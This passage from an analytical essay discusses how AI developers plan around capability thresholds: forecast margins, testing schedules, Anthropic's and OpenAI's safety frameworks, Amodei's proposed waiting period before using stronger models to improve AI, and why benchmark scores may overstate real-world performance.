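The simplest protection is to prepare before the forecast reaches the 0.60 threshold. With a fixed recipe, preparing whenever the forecast is above 0.55 keeps the chance of an unprepared crossing below 5%. If there is a 10% chance of a ten-point jump, the developer would have to prepare at 0.50 to get about the same protection, which widens the margin from five points to the full size of the jump. The wider margin leads to more unnecessary preparation, because a model with a forecast of 0.50 has almost no chance of reaching 0.60 unless the recipe changes.

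A developer can also test the model during training instead of relying on a forecast, but the developer still needs a margin for improvement between tests. In the invented run with a ceiling of 0.60 and a midpoint of 4,000 GPU-hours, a fourfold increase in compute adds at most 10 points and a doubling adds at most about 5. Testing at every doubling requires about half the margin of testing at every fourfold increase.

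Testing schedules based on compute can miss a change of recipe, and they also depend on which compute the developer counts. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 raised total training compute by only 9%. A rule requiring new tests after each doubling of total compute would not have triggered any.

Some early company policies addressed this with effective compute, which counts an improvement in methods as if it were extra compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning. In principle, such a rule covers changes of recipe as well as larger runs, but the developer must first estimate how much a new method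 has helped, and that estimate may be wrong.

Tests at fixed intervals can also catch gains that need no further training, such as those from a better harness or longer reasoning. But when progress speeds up, more can change between tests. The time horizon grows 2.6-fold in six months with METR's doubling time of 131 days, and more than fourfold with the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024.

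Testing after every change to the training recipe would catch jumps like the one in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training when DeepSeek doubled the limit on response length. It would miss abilities that appear late under an unchanged recipe, as the shortcuts did in the string-rewriting experiment. It also requires a rule for which changes call for testing, because a developer that constantly adjusts its methods can't run a full set of tests each time.

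| Planning method | Surprise it handles well | Surprise it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Margin below the threshold | Ordinary forecast error and small jumps | A jump larger than the margin |
| Tests at fixed multiples of compute | Faster improvement than expected within a run | A better recipe or harness at the same compute |
| Tests at fixed intervals | Gradual gains from any source, including new tools | A jump soon after a test |
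| Tests after each recipe change | A jump caused by the change | A late gain under an unchanged recipe |

A sensible plan would combine several of these. Outsiders can easily check intervals and compute multiples. Tests after recipe changes address the largest risk in the threshold example, but they require the developer to disclose, or at least record, what it changed.

### What the company frameworks require

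Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. These terms come from version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026.

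These rules don't mention compute or recipe changes, so they can cover a jump with any cause. However, Anthropic first has to notice the jump, and the 30 days start when it makes its decision about the risk, not when the model is first used. The rules also set deadlines for publishing an analysis, not for testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes a separate review before internal deployment. It lists among its limitations the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

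A forecast alone can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way is for the company to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In the policy's example, methods and compute together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

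In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors it had based the decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on current models. The day before the announcement, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Acting on the forecast gives Anthropic more time than waiting for a model to meet the threshold. As a result of the decision, Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out important information.

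Anthropic used to rely more on explicit margins and a promise to stop. An earlier version of the policy let the company deploy a model under existing safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Its stated reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

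OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, has already produced a warning based on tests. OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when the company published a separate framework for new legal requirements in California and the European Union. That August, a few days of internal tests on the forthcoming Astra model showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the higher of the *Preparedness Framework*'s two levels.

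Under its "cannot rule out" standard, OpenAI treats a threshold as possibly crossed until the evidence shows otherwise, which provides a safety margin. This margin is more flexible than a fixed number of points because it widens when the tests are less certain. But a developer can only apply the standard to a model that already exists, so it may leave little time to prepare.

### Amodei's waiting period

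If a jump is likely to take people by surprise, a planner can try to slow down what happens after it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlines five principles for legislation on the most advanced models, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later extend the wait substantially.

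This rule doesn't depend on predicting the jump, because its waiting period starts when a much stronger model exists. The model may still be dangerous in other ways, but during that period its developer can't use it to produce an even stronger one.

The main argument in favour is that safety work needs time to keep up, as Amodei wrote in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026), the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. The number doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests the extra time was useful.

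A wait also costs the most progress after a jump, when the planner most wants to slow things down. If a new model would make research r times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days loses

W × (1 − 1/r) days of progress

because research continues with the old model in the meantime. A 60-day wait costs 10 days if the new model would make research 20% faster, and 30 days if it would double the speed.

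The same calculation may explain why critics consider the proposal too weak. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The proposal would not provide the extra "year or two" that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

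Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates for two earlier milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The same modelling suggests that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which favours the proposal. The estimates are very uncertain, and forecasts from the same group have been wrong in both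 directions.

Anthropic has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate, and optimistically assumes it would take six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research would continue throughout.

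Competition is the main reason for not waiting longer. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 partly to pressure from investors to keep pace. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A national law would apply the same rule to all developers in the country, but not to those abroad. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

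Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the international problem and recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead for reasonable precautions. The prospects for legislation are uncertain, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

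A waiting period for much stronger models also needs to define "much stronger" in a way that counts cumulative gains. Otherwise a developer could make many small improvements without ever triggering the rule. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests comparing each new model with the last one to complete its wait, so that small improvements add up and eventually trigger a new wait. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor and then test the model for a fixed period, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

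Under this plan, training could continue during the wait. Blocking training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing, and improved methods would accumulate in the meantime. The drawback of allowing training is that a stronger model could be ready soon after the wait ends.

### From a score to its consequences

All these plans assume that a test score indicates what a model can do in practice. That link is uncertain, and a threshold can misclassify models in either direction. Suppose a model that scores above 0.60 has a dangerous ability with probability 50%, and one that scores below it with probability 5%. Given the earlier 11% chance of crossing 0.60, the overall chance that the model has the ability is about 10%. More than two fifths of that chance comes from cases where the model stays below the threshold.

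Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared data published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own companies with METR-style time horizons at 80% success. These horizons were converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Horizon at 80% success | Multiple of OpenAI's internal figure | Multiple of Google's internal figure |
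|---|---|---|
| Index estimate, matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
| Index estimate for the leading models on 1 September 2026 | 133 | 177 |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |

The index estimate for the leading models was 26.7 hours, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The matched figures are a fairer test because they compare each model's practical performance with its own scores, but they still show very large gaps of 33 and 41 times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from the benchmark trend or AI 2027.

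Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, because a program has to mark them. Real work is messier, even in computing.

Critics have replied that the capabilities index may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some real tasks may be impossible for any model. The first objection has some merit, because METR did not measure the 26.7 hours directly and any error in the conversion adds to the apparent gap. The second is hard to check because Anthropic has not published comparable data.

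The point about impossible tasks is probably the best reply. Some requests lack essential information or depend on a system that the model can't access, so a model would fail them however short they were. Suppose that a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon on tasks that can be done, as it is in METR's software data. Adding impossible tasks would then shorten the measured 80% horizon as follows:

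| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 80% horizon, as a share of the horizon on possible tasks |
|---|---|
| 10% | One half |
| 15% | One quarter |
| 18% | One tenth |
| 19% | One twentieth |
| 20% or more | No 80% horizon exists |

A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore produce a large gap without any error in the benchmark. To explain the whole 33-fold gap, about 19.4% of tasks would have to be impossible, which is just under the share at which the horizon disappears. OpenAI's tasks are unlikely to be that close to the limit by coincidence, so other causes probably contribute. A comparison at 50% success would be much more informative, because having 15% of tasks impossible would shorten the measured 50% horizon by only 30%.

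This reply doesn't much help an organisation that wants to hand work over to AI, since unclear requests and missing access are part of the job. Such an organisation would learn more from a trial on its own tasks than from a forecast of a benchmark score. Even so, a model with a 12-minute horizon might speed up research considerably, because researchers can break a long project into pieces that take minutes and check each result.

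Misuse thresholds need a different measure, because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds 10% of the time is far too unreliable for most office work, but it has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. That is enough for someone who can try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has worked. A developer setting a threshold for cyberattacks should therefore look at the best result a model can achieve over many attempts, even if its typical performance is poor.
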